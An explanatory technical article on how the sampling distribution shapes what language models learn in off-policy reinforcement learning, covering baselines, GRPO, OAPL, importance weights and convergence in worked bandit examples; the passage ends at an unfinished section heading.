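# How the sampling distribution shapes what a language model learns in off-policy reinforcement learning

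## Who generates the training samples and who learns from them

In reinforcement learning, a procedure scores outputs, and the training algorithm adjusts a model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Developers of large language models use it after pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next word of a very large body of text. The outputs can come from the model being trained, an older copy of it, another model, or people who wrote them years ago for some other purpose. Off-policy reinforcement learning uses outputs from a source other than the current model, and that source affects what the model learns.

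In reinforcement learning, a language model is a *policy*, meaning a probability distribution over answers given a prompt. The model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) maps this onto the standard terms. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. Appending that token gives the next state, so all the randomness comes from the model. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer. An answer of 1,000 tokens, each with probability 0.99, has a probability of about 0.00004. Small differences in token probabilities also compound into large differences in the probability of the whole answer.

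### One training step

Pan (2026), in *Cool the Sampler, Not the Learner*, trained two models on GSM8K, a collection of school-level maths word problems. At each step, the software drew 16 problems and sampled 8 answers to each. A rule scored the 128 answers for correctness, and the optimiser used the scores to make one small change to the model's weights. Each run had 300 steps. A *rollout* is one complete sampled answer or, when a model acts as an agent, its whole sequence of actions.

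A reward from this sort of check is called a *verifiable reward*. For example, the check might compare a final answer with the known solution or run a program against its tests. For tasks without such a check, developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, on people's judgements about which of two answers is better.

The simplest rule for the update is REINFORCE. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) gives it in this form:

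∇J(θ) = E [ (R(x, y) − b(x)) · ∇ log π(y | x) ],  x ~ D,  y ~ π(· | x)

Here θ stands for the model's weights and J(θ) for its average reward. ∇ gives the direction to move the weights to increase a quantity fastest. E is an average over prompts x from the training set D and answers y from the policy π. R(x, y) is the reward. The *baseline* b(x) is a reference reward for the prompt, and the difference R − b is the *advantage*. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook, reads the formula as two factors, a direction that makes the answer more likely and a number for how good the answer was. The update makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

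When a model learns from its own samples, subtracting a baseline (the same number from every reward) leaves the average update unchanged and only makes the estimate less noisy. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) explains that probabilities sum to one whatever the weights are, so the average of ∇ log π over the model's own answers is exactly zero. The baseline multiplies this average, so it adds nothing to the average update.

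*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which uses the mean reward of a group of answers to the same prompt as its baseline. An answer's advantage is its reward minus this mean, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If 2 of 8 answers are correct and rewards are 1 or 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. A group whose answers are all right or all wrong contributes no reward signal.

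All of this depends on the last term of the formula, y ~ π(· | x), which means that the answers are sampled from the policy being trained. If they come from some other fixed distribution, the same average is no longer the gradient of expected reward, as Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) point out in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*.

Suppose a model can give two answers, A and B, which both always earn reward 1, and the baseline is zero. If the model trains on its own samples, the average update is zero. But if the model gives A a probability of 0.5 and the distribution that supplies the training answers gives it 0.8, the average update raises A's logit in proportion to 0.8 − 0.5. The model moves towards the sampling distribution even though the rewards favor neither answer. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, call this component of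 the update *drift*. A baseline of 1 would remove it here, so when the samples come from another distribution, the baseline affects the direction of training as well as the noise.

### How sampler and learner come apart

The *sampler* μ, or behaviour policy, is the distribution that the training answers come from. The *learner* π is the policy whose weights the optimiser updates. Training is *on-policy* when the two are the same distribution and *off-policy* when they differ.

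The literature uses "on-policy" more loosely, so many runs called on-policy are slightly off-policy under the strict definition. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that GRPO usually counts as on-policy because its samples come from the current policy or a very recent version of it. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, also uses the term while setting aside numerical differences between software packages.

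Generating long answers takes more time than training on them, so large systems often do both at the same time on separate machines. The sampler then uses old weights. *Policy lag*, or staleness, is the number of weight updates between the copy that generated a sample and the copy that trains on it. If the sampler receives new weights every N updates, *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) counts the lag from 0 to N − 1 and then starts again at 0. The weights can also change partway through an answer. In the run that *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes, a group of answers could begin under one version of the weights and finish under a later one. Coding agents make this worse because some of their episodes end within minutes and others take hours or days.

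PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the standard algorithm before GRPO, collects a batch of answers and trains on it several times. Other systems split one large batch into mini-batches and update the weights after each. In both cases, the first update is on-policy, but later updates use answers generated before the weights changed.

**Different software or precision.** Developers generate answers with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another. Even with identical weights, the two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same text, which is called *engine mismatch*. One cause is that rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. Marek and Ryabinin give an extreme example in a 4-bit number format, where (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 is 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) is 2. Ordinary training formats have the same problem, but the differences are much smaller.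 Mixture-of-experts models, which route each token through a few of many sub-networks, amplify the mismatch because a tiny numerical difference can change which sub-networks a token goes through.

Sources disagree somewhat about how far engineering can reduce the mismatch between training and inference. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) reports that replacing the usual 16-bit format, BF16, with the more precise FP16 virtually eliminates it. Marek and Ryabinin say the change greatly reduces the mismatch but does not eliminate it. In *Avalon-M1*, generation and training shared one engine and one set of weights, but a small numerical difference remained because they computed the same function with different low-level routines.

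Temperature sharpens or flattens the sampler's distribution. At temperature T, the sampler raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. With T = 0.8, a choice between two tokens at 80% and 20% becomes roughly 85% and 15%. Pan ran the sampler at 0.8 and the learner at 1, so their distributions differed from the start even with the same weights.

When **another model or a human author** writes the training text, the sampling distribution need not resemble the learner's, so the text may include sentences that the learner would almost never produce.

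Training is *offline* when it uses a fixed dataset that receives no new samples. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from off-policy, which concerns who wrote the answers. Training is often both, but it can be one without the other. A stored set of the learner's own answers is on-policy for the first update and becomes more outdated with each later one. An asynchronous run is off-policy but not offline, and its sampler catches up with the learner each time its weights are refreshed.

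Lag and engine mismatch usually occur together. Zheng and colleagues separate them by factoring the *importance weight*, the learner's probability of a sample divided by the sampler's, which algorithms use to correct for the difference:

π_new / μ_old = (π_old / μ_old) × (π_new / π_old)

The importance weight is the product of two factors, the first from engine mismatch and the second from lag. Suppose the generating software gives a token a probability of 0.20, the training software gives it 0.21 with the same parameters, and the learner gives it 0.30 after some updates. Mismatch contributes a factor of 0.21/0.20 = 1.05 and lag contributes 0.30/0.21 ≈ 1.43, so the weight is 0.30/0.20 = 1.5.

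### Where the common methods get their answers

*Supervised fine-tuning* raises the probability of given texts without any rewards, so it is a form of maximum likelihood training. It is closely related to REINFORCE. Marek and Ryabinin note that the policy gradient is supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers if every correct answer has advantage 1, every wrong one has advantage 0, and the sampler never receives new weights. They also point out the puzzle that supervised fine-tuning is generally stable on text from a different model or a human, while reinforcement learning can fail because of small numerical differences.

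*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it as a way to pursue the usual goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback, high reward without straying far from a frozen reference policy, with no sampling during training. For each pair the loss is

−log σ( β log [π(y⁺) / π_ref(y⁺)] − β log [π(y⁻) / π_ref(y⁻)] )

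where y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ the rejected one, π_ref the reference policy and σ the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β sets how strongly the method holds the learner to the reference. Each update makes y⁺ more likely and y⁻ less likely, with larger steps on pairs that the learner currently ranks the wrong way round.

In *distillation*, a student model learns from a teacher model, using either the teacher's text or its probabilities for every possible next token. The student normally trains on text that the teacher or a human wrote. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the text, and the teacher supplies its next-token probabilities at each position in that text. Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that this is useful because once a student has made a wrong step in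 a maths solution, the teacher's own solution no longer shows how to continue.

*DeepSeekMath* compares training methods by where their data comes from. The table uses the same comparison and adds distillation. Here, rejection-sampling fine-tuning means supervised fine-tuning on only the sampled answers that were correct.

| Method | Source of the answers | Training signal |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Human authors or another model | Every answer becomes more likely |
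| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | The starting model | Correct answers become more likely |
| Online rejection-sampling fine-tuning | The current learner | Correct answers become more likely |
| DPO | Usually the starting model | Preferred against rejected answer |
| GRPO | The learner or a recent copy | Reward relative to the group |
| Distillation | Usually the teacher | Teacher's text or probabilities |
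| On-policy distillation | The learner | Teacher's probabilities |

The second and third rows differ only in the sampler, which makes them a natural pair for an experiment.

### Distance, reach and success

*KL divergence* measures how far one distribution is from another. KL(P ‖ Q) is the average of log(P/Q) over samples from P, so the order matters. Suppose P assigns 50% probability to each of two answers, while Q assigns them 99% and 1%. KL(P ‖ Q) is about 1.61, because half of P's samples are the answer that has only 1% probability under Q. KL(Q ‖ P) is only about 0.64. If Q assigned the second answer zero probability, KL(P ‖ Q) would be infinite, but KL(Q ‖ P) would rise only to about 0.69.

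If P is the teacher and Q is the student, KL(P‖Q) is called *forward KL* and KL(Q‖P) is called *reverse KL*. Minimising forward KL is equivalent to maximum likelihood training on the teacher's samples, as *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) notes. Song and Zheng give the example of a teacher distribution with two peaks and a student that can form only one. Minimising forward KL spreads the student over both peaks and the gap between them, while minimising reverse KL concentrates it on one of the peaks.

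On-policy training can use either forward or reverse KL, since the source of the samples and the divergence are separate choices. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) varied both and measured entropy, the spread of the student's token choices. Forward KL raised entropy and reverse KL lowered it, whether or not the text was sampled on-policy. On-policy sampling raised entropy slightly, but the choice of divergence had two to three times as large an effect.

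The *support* of a policy is the set of answers with non-zero probability. For a language model, this definition excludes very little, because plain sampling gives almost any string some probability. A correct proof with a probability of one in a trillion is in the support, but it will almost certainly not appear in a thousand samples. *Effective support* is the set of answers likely to appear within a realistic number of samples. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, measure something close to it by recording which problems yield a verified correct answer within a stated number of samples.

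*Coverage* is how much probability the sampler gives to the answers that a good policy would give. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures it with a coverage profile, which is the share of the good policy's answers that it produces at least N times as often as the sampler does. A low profile means good coverage. Suppose a good policy splits its probability evenly between two solutions, and the sampler gives them 10% and 0.1%. The good policy then produces them 5 and 500 times as often as the sampler does. At N = 100 the profile is one half, so half of the good policy's answers are unlikely to appear in about a hundred samples from the sampler.

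*pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each sample is correct independently with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a pass@1 of 2% and a pass@100 of about 87%. Averaged over several problems, pass@1 and pass@100 can move in opposite directions. If a model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, and training raises one rate to 50% but lowers the other to zero, average pass@1 rises from 2% to 25% while average pass@100 falls from about 87% to 50%.

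### What the evidence has to answer

When a model learns from its own samples, the REINFORCE update points towards higher average reward. When a different policy generates the samples and nothing corrects for the mismatch, the updates may move the model away from the best policy even if it starts there, so theoretical analysis is needed to determine where training converges.

Even if an update rule has the right optimum, training can collapse before reaching it. A sampler that periodically copies the learner's weights also copies the learner's errors. Whether training stays stable is mainly a question for controlled experiments and reports from large runs.

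Training may only increase the frequency of answers the sampler already gave, or it may also enable the model to produce new ones. Improvement on the sampled problems may or may not carry over to other tasks. Researchers disagree about how much current methods do beyond making existing answers more frequent, and they can't resolve this using pass@1 alone.

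## Theory: what training converges to when samples are not reweighted

Suppose a developer samples answers from one fixed distribution, scores them, and trains on them without importance weights until the model stops changing. If the problem is small enough, we can derive the exact distribution where training stops. The small problem here has one prompt and a short list of possible answers, which researchers call a *bandit*. The policy is *tabular*, meaning that it has a separate adjustable number (a *logit*) for each answer. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

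This section uses one example throughout, with three possible answers:

| Answer | Reward | Sampler's probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.39 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.01 |

The sampler's mean reward is 0.544. C is clearly the best answer, but the sampler rarely produces it.

### Reward-weighted training

The simplest rule raises the log-probability of each sampled answer in proportion to its reward. On average it maximises

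J(π) = Σ μ(y) r(y) log π(y)

where the sum runs over all answers y. Let Z be the sampler's mean reward, Σ μ(y) r(y), and let q(y) = μ(y) r(y) / Z. If no reward is negative, q is a probability distribution, and J(π) equals −Z · KL(q ‖ π) plus a term that does not depend on π. Maximising J therefore means minimising the KL divergence from q to π, which reaches zero only when π = q. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, show that each gradient step on such samples is a step down this divergence. Training converges to

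π(y) ∝ μ(y) r(y)

The sampler's probabilities remain in the result as a factor, however long training lasts. In the example, the learner's probabilities converge to about 0.55 for A, 0.43 for B and 0.02 for C. If the sampler had given A, B and C probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, with the same rewards, the learner's would converge to about 0.21, 0.25 and 0.55. The learner's starting point affects neither limit.

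When rewards are 0 or 1, training converges to the sampler's distribution restricted to correct answers. The model then answers the prompt correctly every time, but a proof method that made up 1% of the sampler's correct answers still makes up 1% of the model's.

Other weights work the same way. Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic*, note that any non-negative weight u(y) leads to a limit proportional to μ(y) u(y). A common choice is exponential:

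π(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(r(y) / T)

The temperature T sets how strongly the weights favour high rewards. At T = 1, the probabilities in the example converge to 0.57, 0.41 and 0.02, close to the sampler's own. At T = 0.1, they converge to 0.19, 0.34 and 0.47.

Sharp weights are risky when there are few samples. Only about 8% of groups of eight answers contain C. If a group has four As, three Bs and one C, fitting that group alone at T = 0.1 would give C a probability of 92%, while fitting most other groups would give it zero. Sakhi and colleagues warn that this kind of training can quickly concentrate on the few highest-scoring samples.

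The original sampler's influence fades if the developer periodically replaces the sampler with the trained model. After n complete rounds of reward-weighted training, the distribution that training converges to is proportional to μ(y) r(y)ⁿ. C becomes the most likely answer after eight rounds and reaches 77% after ten. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues proved in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (2021) that this kind of repeated fitting converges to an optimal policy when the policy is tabular. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026) lists the conditions of their proof, which include strictly positive rewards and a starting policy that gives every action some probability.

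### The baseline decides which answers survive

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, studied what the baseline does when the sampler stays fixed. Their method, AsymRE, is REINFORCE with an adjustable baseline V and no importance weights. Write m for the sampler's mean reward. The average update then moves the logit of answer y in proportion to

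μ(y) (r(y) − V) − (m − V) π(y)

The first term is a constant push. It is large for answers that are both frequent and well above the baseline. The second term depends on the answer's current probability, and its sign depends on whether V is below or above m.

When V is below m, the second term holds back answers that are already likely, and the probabilities settle where the two terms balance. Arnal and colleagues prove that the limit is

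π(y) = max(0, μ(y) (r(y) − V) − c) / (m − V)

where the cut-off c makes the probabilities sum to 1. This limit has at least the sampler's mean reward, and it does not depend on where the learner started. Raising V can only remove answers from it.

When V equals m, the second term vanishes. Each logit then changes at a constant rate, so the answer with the largest μ(y) (r(y) − V) ends up with all the probability, unless there is a tie. When V is above m, the second term favours answers that are already likely. The probability still typically ends up on a single answer, but the result can depend on the starting point.

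| Sampler's probabilities | V | Limit for A, B, C | Mean reward of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.39, 0.01 | 0 | 0.55, 0.43, 0.02 | 0.55 |
| 0.60, 0.39, 0.01 | 0.5 | 0, 0.89, 0.11 | 0.65 |
| 0.60, 0.39, 0.01 | 0.52 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.60, 0.39, 0.01 | 0.55 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.30, 0.30, 0.40 | 0 | 0.21, 0.25, 0.55 | 0.80 |

At V = 0.55, training drives the probability of C, the best answer, to zero. C's advantage is nine times B's, but the sampler produces B 39 times as often, so B gets the larger total update. Refreshing the sampler afterwards does not help, because the new sampler never produces C.

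The row for V = 0.52 shows that a baseline can be too high even when it is below the sampler's mean. By the formula, C disappears once V passes about 0.516. Arnal and colleagues prove a general version of this result for repeated rounds. If V is below the sampler's mean, the mean reward never falls from one round to the next, but it reaches the best possible value only if V is also below a second threshold that depends on the sampler.

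A very low baseline is safe but slow. C takes ten rounds to reach 77% with V = 0, but only three to reach 76% with V = 0.5.

### Why on-policy training recovers the best answer

When the samples come from the learner itself, V drops out of the average update, which becomes

π(y) (r(y) − m(π))

where m(π) is the learner's current mean reward. The only stable points are policies that give all their probability to the highest-reward answers, whatever the value of V.

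Suppose the learner starts as a copy of the sampler. Its first on-policy update is identical to the off-policy update with V = 0.544, and both favour B. But as B becomes more common, the on-policy mean reward rises towards 0.6 and B's advantage shrinks to zero. C's advantage stays near 0.4, so C eventually overtakes B. Off-policy, B's advantage stays the same because the stored samples still contain many As, which keep the mean reward below B's.

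GRPO's group-mean baseline estimates m, so with a fixed sampler, this standard choice puts the baseline at the value where the set of surviving answers collapses.

### Testing the threshold in bandits and language models

Arnal and colleagues first tested the theorem on a simulated bandit with 100 answers, or arms. They drew each arm's reward uniformly between 0 and 1 and used a sampler with a mean reward of about 0.54. The trained policy still chose among many arms when the baseline was below that mean, but only one when the baseline was at or above it. With a fixed sampler, the policy's mean reward never exceeded about 0.89 at any baseline, although the best arm had a reward of 0.999.

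They then refreshed the sampler 40 times, with 500 updates between refreshes. With baselines at or above the initial mean, the policy got stuck on a poor arm. Baselines of 0.525 and 0.54, slightly below the mean, still led to a worse policy than baselines of 0.5 or less, as the second threshold predicts.

The language model runs used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B on MATH, a set of 12,500 high-school competition problems. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1. Each prompt had eight samples, and the sampler received new weights every 250 updates. The baseline was the group's mean reward plus an offset, which ranged from −0.5 to 0.3 for Llama. Training accuracy generally improved as the offset rose towards zero from below. At zero and above, accuracy collapsed, and it collapsed sooner for larger offsets. In a separate comparison with seven Llama runs per setting, all seven collapsed at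 offset zero, while training stayed stable at −0.1. The Qwen runs supported the same conclusion.

The theory predicts well where the collapse occurs, but not quite what kind of collapse it is. In the bandit, a policy that settles on one answer can still earn a decent reward, whereas the language models lost almost all their accuracy. Arnal and colleagues argue that a model needs diversity to handle many different problems, and they did see its entropy fall. This explanation is plausible, but the theorem does not prove it. The result is for a sampler up to 250 updates old, so it does not show that a group-mean baseline fails when the sampler is fresh.

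### Group-relative REINFORCE without an on-policy assumption

The group-mean baseline also has a justification that does not mention the sampler at all. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, start from a different goal, which is to raise the reward while paying a KL penalty of strength β for moving away from the current policy π_t. At the optimum of this goal, the quantity

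r(y) − β log [π(y) / π_t(y)]

is the same for every answer. For any set of answers, one can therefore penalise the squared difference in this quantity between each pair. Before the first update, π equals π_t and the logarithms are zero. The first gradient step then raises each answer's log-probability in proportion to its reward minus the group mean, which is exactly group-relative REINFORCE. The derivation works for answers from any source.

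However, it justifies only the form of one step and does not show that many such steps lead to the best policy. Yao and colleagues give a counterexample with three answers, whose rewards are 0, 0.8 and 1 and whose sampler probabilities are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Group-relative REINFORCE on those samples converges to the second answer, which has reward 0.8, instead of the third, which has reward 1.

They conclude that off-policy training needs either some limit on how far the policy moves or a better choice of training samples. Lowering the baseline is one such limit, because it is equivalent to adding a term that trains the policy to imitate every sampled answer, good or bad, which keeps it close to the sampler.

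Cao and colleagues ask when off-policy updates at least leave the best policy unchanged. They show that without a KL penalty, this requires importance weights on whole answers, except those whose reward equals the baseline. With a KL penalty towards a reference policy, the weights are unnecessary if the algorithm subtracts the penalty from each answer's reward before computing the baseline. At the optimum, every answer then has the same penalised reward and therefore zero advantage, so the updates don't change the policy, whichever policy generated the samples.

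In the three-answer example, take the original sampler as the reference and set β = 0.1. The optimum is the exponential limit from before, 0.19, 0.34 and 0.47. The penalised reward is 0.61 for all three answers:

- A: 0.5 − 0.1 × log(0.19 / 0.60) ≈ 0.61
- B: 0.6 − 0.1 × log(0.34 / 0.39) ≈ 0.61
- C: 1.0 − 0.1 × log(0.47 / 0.01) ≈ 0.61

If the reference policy is different from the sampler, this optimum does not depend on the sampler. The sampler still has to produce a wide enough range of answers for training to find the optimum, and Cao and colleagues' guarantee for this method assumes that the samples cover every policy the learner could become. Slightly lowering the baseline weakens that requirement, because the guarantee then compares the learner only with policies that the samples cover well.

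### Why OAPL works with very old samples

Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, built a practical method on this idea and called it OAPL. They use the sampler itself as the reference policy, so the intended limit is μ(y) exp(r(y) / β). For each sampled answer, the loss is

( β log [π(y) / μ(y)] − A(y) )²

where A(y) is the reward minus an estimate of the best achievable penalised reward, which the algorithm computes from the group. This is ordinary least-squares regression. The learner's log-probability relative to the sampler should match the advantage, and no importance weight multiplies the gradient.

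On competition maths, Ritter and colleagues refreshed OAPL's sampler every 50 updates and compared it with GRPO trained on samples at most one update old. OAPL scored higher on all three benchmarks. On coding, they trained in two rounds, using samples up to about 400 updates old. The resulting model matched DeepCoder, a public model trained with a variant of GRPO, using about 200,000 samples to DeepCoder's 650,000. These comparisons change several things at once, so they show that old samples can work but not which part of the method makes them work.

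Sakhi and colleagues offer an explanation they call implicit pessimism. The method raises the probability of good answers by less than its intended target would, especially for answers with very high advantages. This helps when a few lucky samples would otherwise dominate training.

Their analysis starts from the fact that probabilities must sum to 1. Let ρ(y) = π(y) / μ(y) be the factor by which training multiplies an answer's probability. At a stationary point of the OAPL loss,

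log ρ(y) + λ ρ(y) = A(y) / β

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. If λ = 0, the factor is exp(A/β), which is the intended exponential target. If λ is positive, the solution is

ρ(y) = W(λ exp(A(y) / β)) / λ

where W is the Lambert function, the inverse of w·eʷ. W grows only logarithmically for large inputs, so this factor grows roughly in line with the advantage when the advantage is large, while the intended factor grows exponentially. If λ is negative, the factor is even larger than the exponential one, and small errors in the advantage can change it a great deal.

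The sign of λ depends on the baseline. It is positive when the average of exp(A/β) under the sampler is above 1. Lowering the baseline raises all the advantages, and therefore this average, which makes the target more conservative. Arnal and colleagues also recommend lowering the baseline, based on their analysis of a different loss.

OAPL's formula for the advantage gives λ the wrong sign. Within each group, exp(A/β) averages exactly 1. But an answer's advantage varies with the other answers in its group, and the loss depends on its average advantage. The exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials, so when exp(A/β) is computed from these average advantages, its overall average falls below 1 and λ becomes negative. Ritter and colleagues allowed separate temperatures for the advantage and the regression. According to Sakhi and colleagues, the much higher temperature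 for the advantage brings the baseline close to the group mean and moves λ back towards positive values.

Sakhi and colleagues propose a simpler fix, which sets the advantage to the reward minus the group mean, plus β, and guarantees that λ is at least 1. In the three-answer example with β = 0.1 and an exact mean, λ is about 1.05 and the limiting probabilities are 0.47, 0.49 and 0.04. C's probability rises by a factor of 4, compared with 47 under the exponential target. The smaller increase is a disadvantage in this example, because C is the best answer and there is no sampling noise. It helps when the algorithm sees only a few answers per prompt.

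They tested the fix on Qwen3-8B with groups of four. At a lag of 32 updates, their version stayed stable for β of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, while OAPL collapsed at small values of β. Their version was also more stable than OAPL at lags of 128 and 256. The OAPL formula they compared against has a single temperature, so the experiment supports their criticism of the original formula more than it tests the two-temperature version that Ritter and colleagues ran.

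### When old samples speed up learning

Wang and colleagues found a case where a fixed sampler helps, whereas so far it has been something to compensate for. Their algorithm, RE(S), uses reward-weighted training with no baseline and copies the model's current weights to the sampler every S updates, so RE(1) is on-policy REINFORCE.

For a bandit with positive rewards and one best answer, they prove that RE(S) reaches the best policy for any fixed S if the learning rate is small enough. Unlike earlier proofs, this one does not require the learner to finish fitting each batch. The gap to the best reward eventually shrinks in proportion to one over the number of updates, and a larger S affects only the length of the early phase.

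In that early phase, training on old samples can work better than on-policy training if the starting policy is weak. On-policy training follows the steepest immediate rise in reward, which may lead first to a common, fairly good answer. In the three-answer example, the logit of B, the second-best answer, initially grows almost five times as fast as that of C, the best. Once the second-best answer dominates, the best one is so rare in the learner's own samples that its probability barely changes.

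With a larger S, the learner instead moves towards μ(y) r(y), which always improves the best answer's odds. In the example, each full round multiplies the odds of C relative to B by 1/0.6 (about 1.67), no matter how rare C is.

Wang and colleagues quantify this for a problem with K answers, where the best answer starts with a small probability x. On-policy training needs at least on the order of 1/xᴷ⁻¹ updates, while RE(S) with S around 1/x needs at most on the order of (1/x) log(1/x). With three answers and x = 0.01, these bounds are 10,000 and about 460 updates, ignoring constants. In simulations with 10 and 100 answers, on-policy training stalled for a long time at the second-best reward, while RE(S) with S = 512 progressed steadily towards the best.

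These results use exact average updates, which include every answer in proportion to its probability, whereas a real batch includes only the answers that were sampled. In the 100-answer simulation, the best answer starts with a probability of 0.1%, so a group of eight samples would contain it less than 1% of the time. Old samples can preserve the influence of a rare good answer, but only if the sampler produced it.

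### What one prompt and a table of answers leave out

A language model trains on thousands of prompts, each with its own mean reward. With rewards of 0 and 1, a single baseline of 0.5 would be above the threshold for a problem the sampler solves 20% of the time and below it for one it solves 80% of the time. Arnal and colleagues avoided this by setting the baseline relative to each prompt's mean.

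More importantly, the theory leaves out generalisation between prompts. Training a tabular policy on one prompt does not affect its responses to any other. Arnal and colleagues point out that language models could hardly learn this way, since each prompt gets only a handful of samples. Training works because prompts such as "Please solve 2 + 3" and "Compute 2 + 3" share most of the same weights. In their results, the baseline affected test accuracy less than training accuracy, which is some indication of how much this generalisation matters.

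Sharing what is learned between prompts can change the limit. Suppose the three-answer problem comes in two wordings, and the sampler gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 on the first and 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 on the second. If the learner treats the wordings separately, reward-weighted training converges to 2% for C on the first and 55% on the second. If it cannot tell them apart and trains equally on both, it learns from the pooled samples, and the limit on each wording is about 35% for A, 32% for B and 32% for C. Real networks share only part of what they learn between prompts, and the tabular theorems can't be used to predict how much.

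## Theory: reweighting samples from another distribution, and what it costs

When a model trains on unweighted samples from a fixed distribution, the result depends on the sampler's probabilities. Importance weights remove this dependence from the average update, but they add noise. The noise grows so quickly with the length of an answer that practical methods replace the exact weights with approximations, each of which introduces a bias.

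### Why the weights work

The average of any quantity f over the learner's answers equals a weighted average over the sampler's answers:

Σ π(y) f(y) = Σ μ(y) · [π(y) / μ(y)] · f(y)

The right side only multiplies and divides by μ(y). The ratio w(y) = π(y) / μ(y) is the importance weight. If f is the REINFORCE term, the left side is the on-policy gradient, so

∇J = E [ w(y) (r(y) − b) ∇ log π(y) ],  y ~ μ

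Reweighting also stops the baseline from biasing the gradient. Han and Hu (2026) show in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that the weighted average of ∇ log π over the sampler's answers equals its plain average over the learner's answers, which is zero.

Take the three answers from the previous section, and suppose that the learner has already moved a long way from the sampler:

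| Answer | Reward | Sampler | Learner | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 50 |

The learner's mean reward is 0.78, and so is the weighted average reward over the sampler's answers. The average weighted update changes the logits of A, B and C in proportion to −0.056, −0.054 and +0.11, exactly as on-policy training would. Without weights, and with the sampler's mean reward as the baseline, B's logit would increase the most.

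### Answers the sampler never produces

The identity requires μ(y) to be positive wherever π(y) is. If the sampler gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, the weighted average reward would be 0.28 instead of 0.78, and the update would not depend on C's reward. No choice of weights can correct this, because C is never sampled.

For plain sampling from a language model, the condition usually holds in theory. An answer outside the sampler's effective support would get an enormous weight if it appeared, which keeps the estimate correct on average, but such an answer almost never appears in a real batch. Some samplers also give some answers a probability of exactly zero, for example when the software allows only the few hundred most likely tokens at each step.

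### Effective sample size

In the example, C supplies 64% of the learner's mean reward but only 1% of the samples. The usual measure of this problem for n samples is the effective sample size:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

It equals n when all weights are equal and 1 when a single sample has all the weight. For large n it depends on the *chi-square divergence*, χ²(π ‖ μ) = Σ π(y)² / μ(y) − 1, which is also the variance of the weights, since their mean under the sampler is 1. *ProxPI* (2026), a robotics paper, gives the relation as

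ESS = n / (1 + χ²)

The χ² divergence in the example is about 24, so the effective sample size is 4% of the batch, or about 5 answers out of 128. According to *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), if the weights are only weakly correlated with the gradients, the weighted gradient is about as noisy as an on-policy gradient from that smaller number of samples. The χ² divergence is always at least as large as the KL divergence and has no upper limit. For some simple policies with continuous actions, it is infinite (*Sample complexity of variance-reduced policy gradient*, 2026).

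The effective sample size computed from a batch can be far too high. About 28% of batches of 128 answers contain no C. The weights in such a batch, 0.33 and 0.77, are fairly even, so the formula gives about 85%, although the true figure is 4%. Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues (2026) warn of this in *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy*. A low value is a sign of trouble, but a high one does not prove that the sampler and learner are close.

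Estimates from another distribution's samples can be less noisy than estimates from the learner's own. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) derives the sampler with the lowest variance, whose probabilities are proportional to π(y) |f(y)|. To estimate the mean reward here, that sampler would draw A, B and C with probabilities of about 0.13, 0.23 and 0.64, and every weighted reward would then be exactly 0.78. Constructing this sampler requires knowing the rewards in advance, and there is no reason to expect a stale copy of the learner to resemble it.

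### How the weights grow with length

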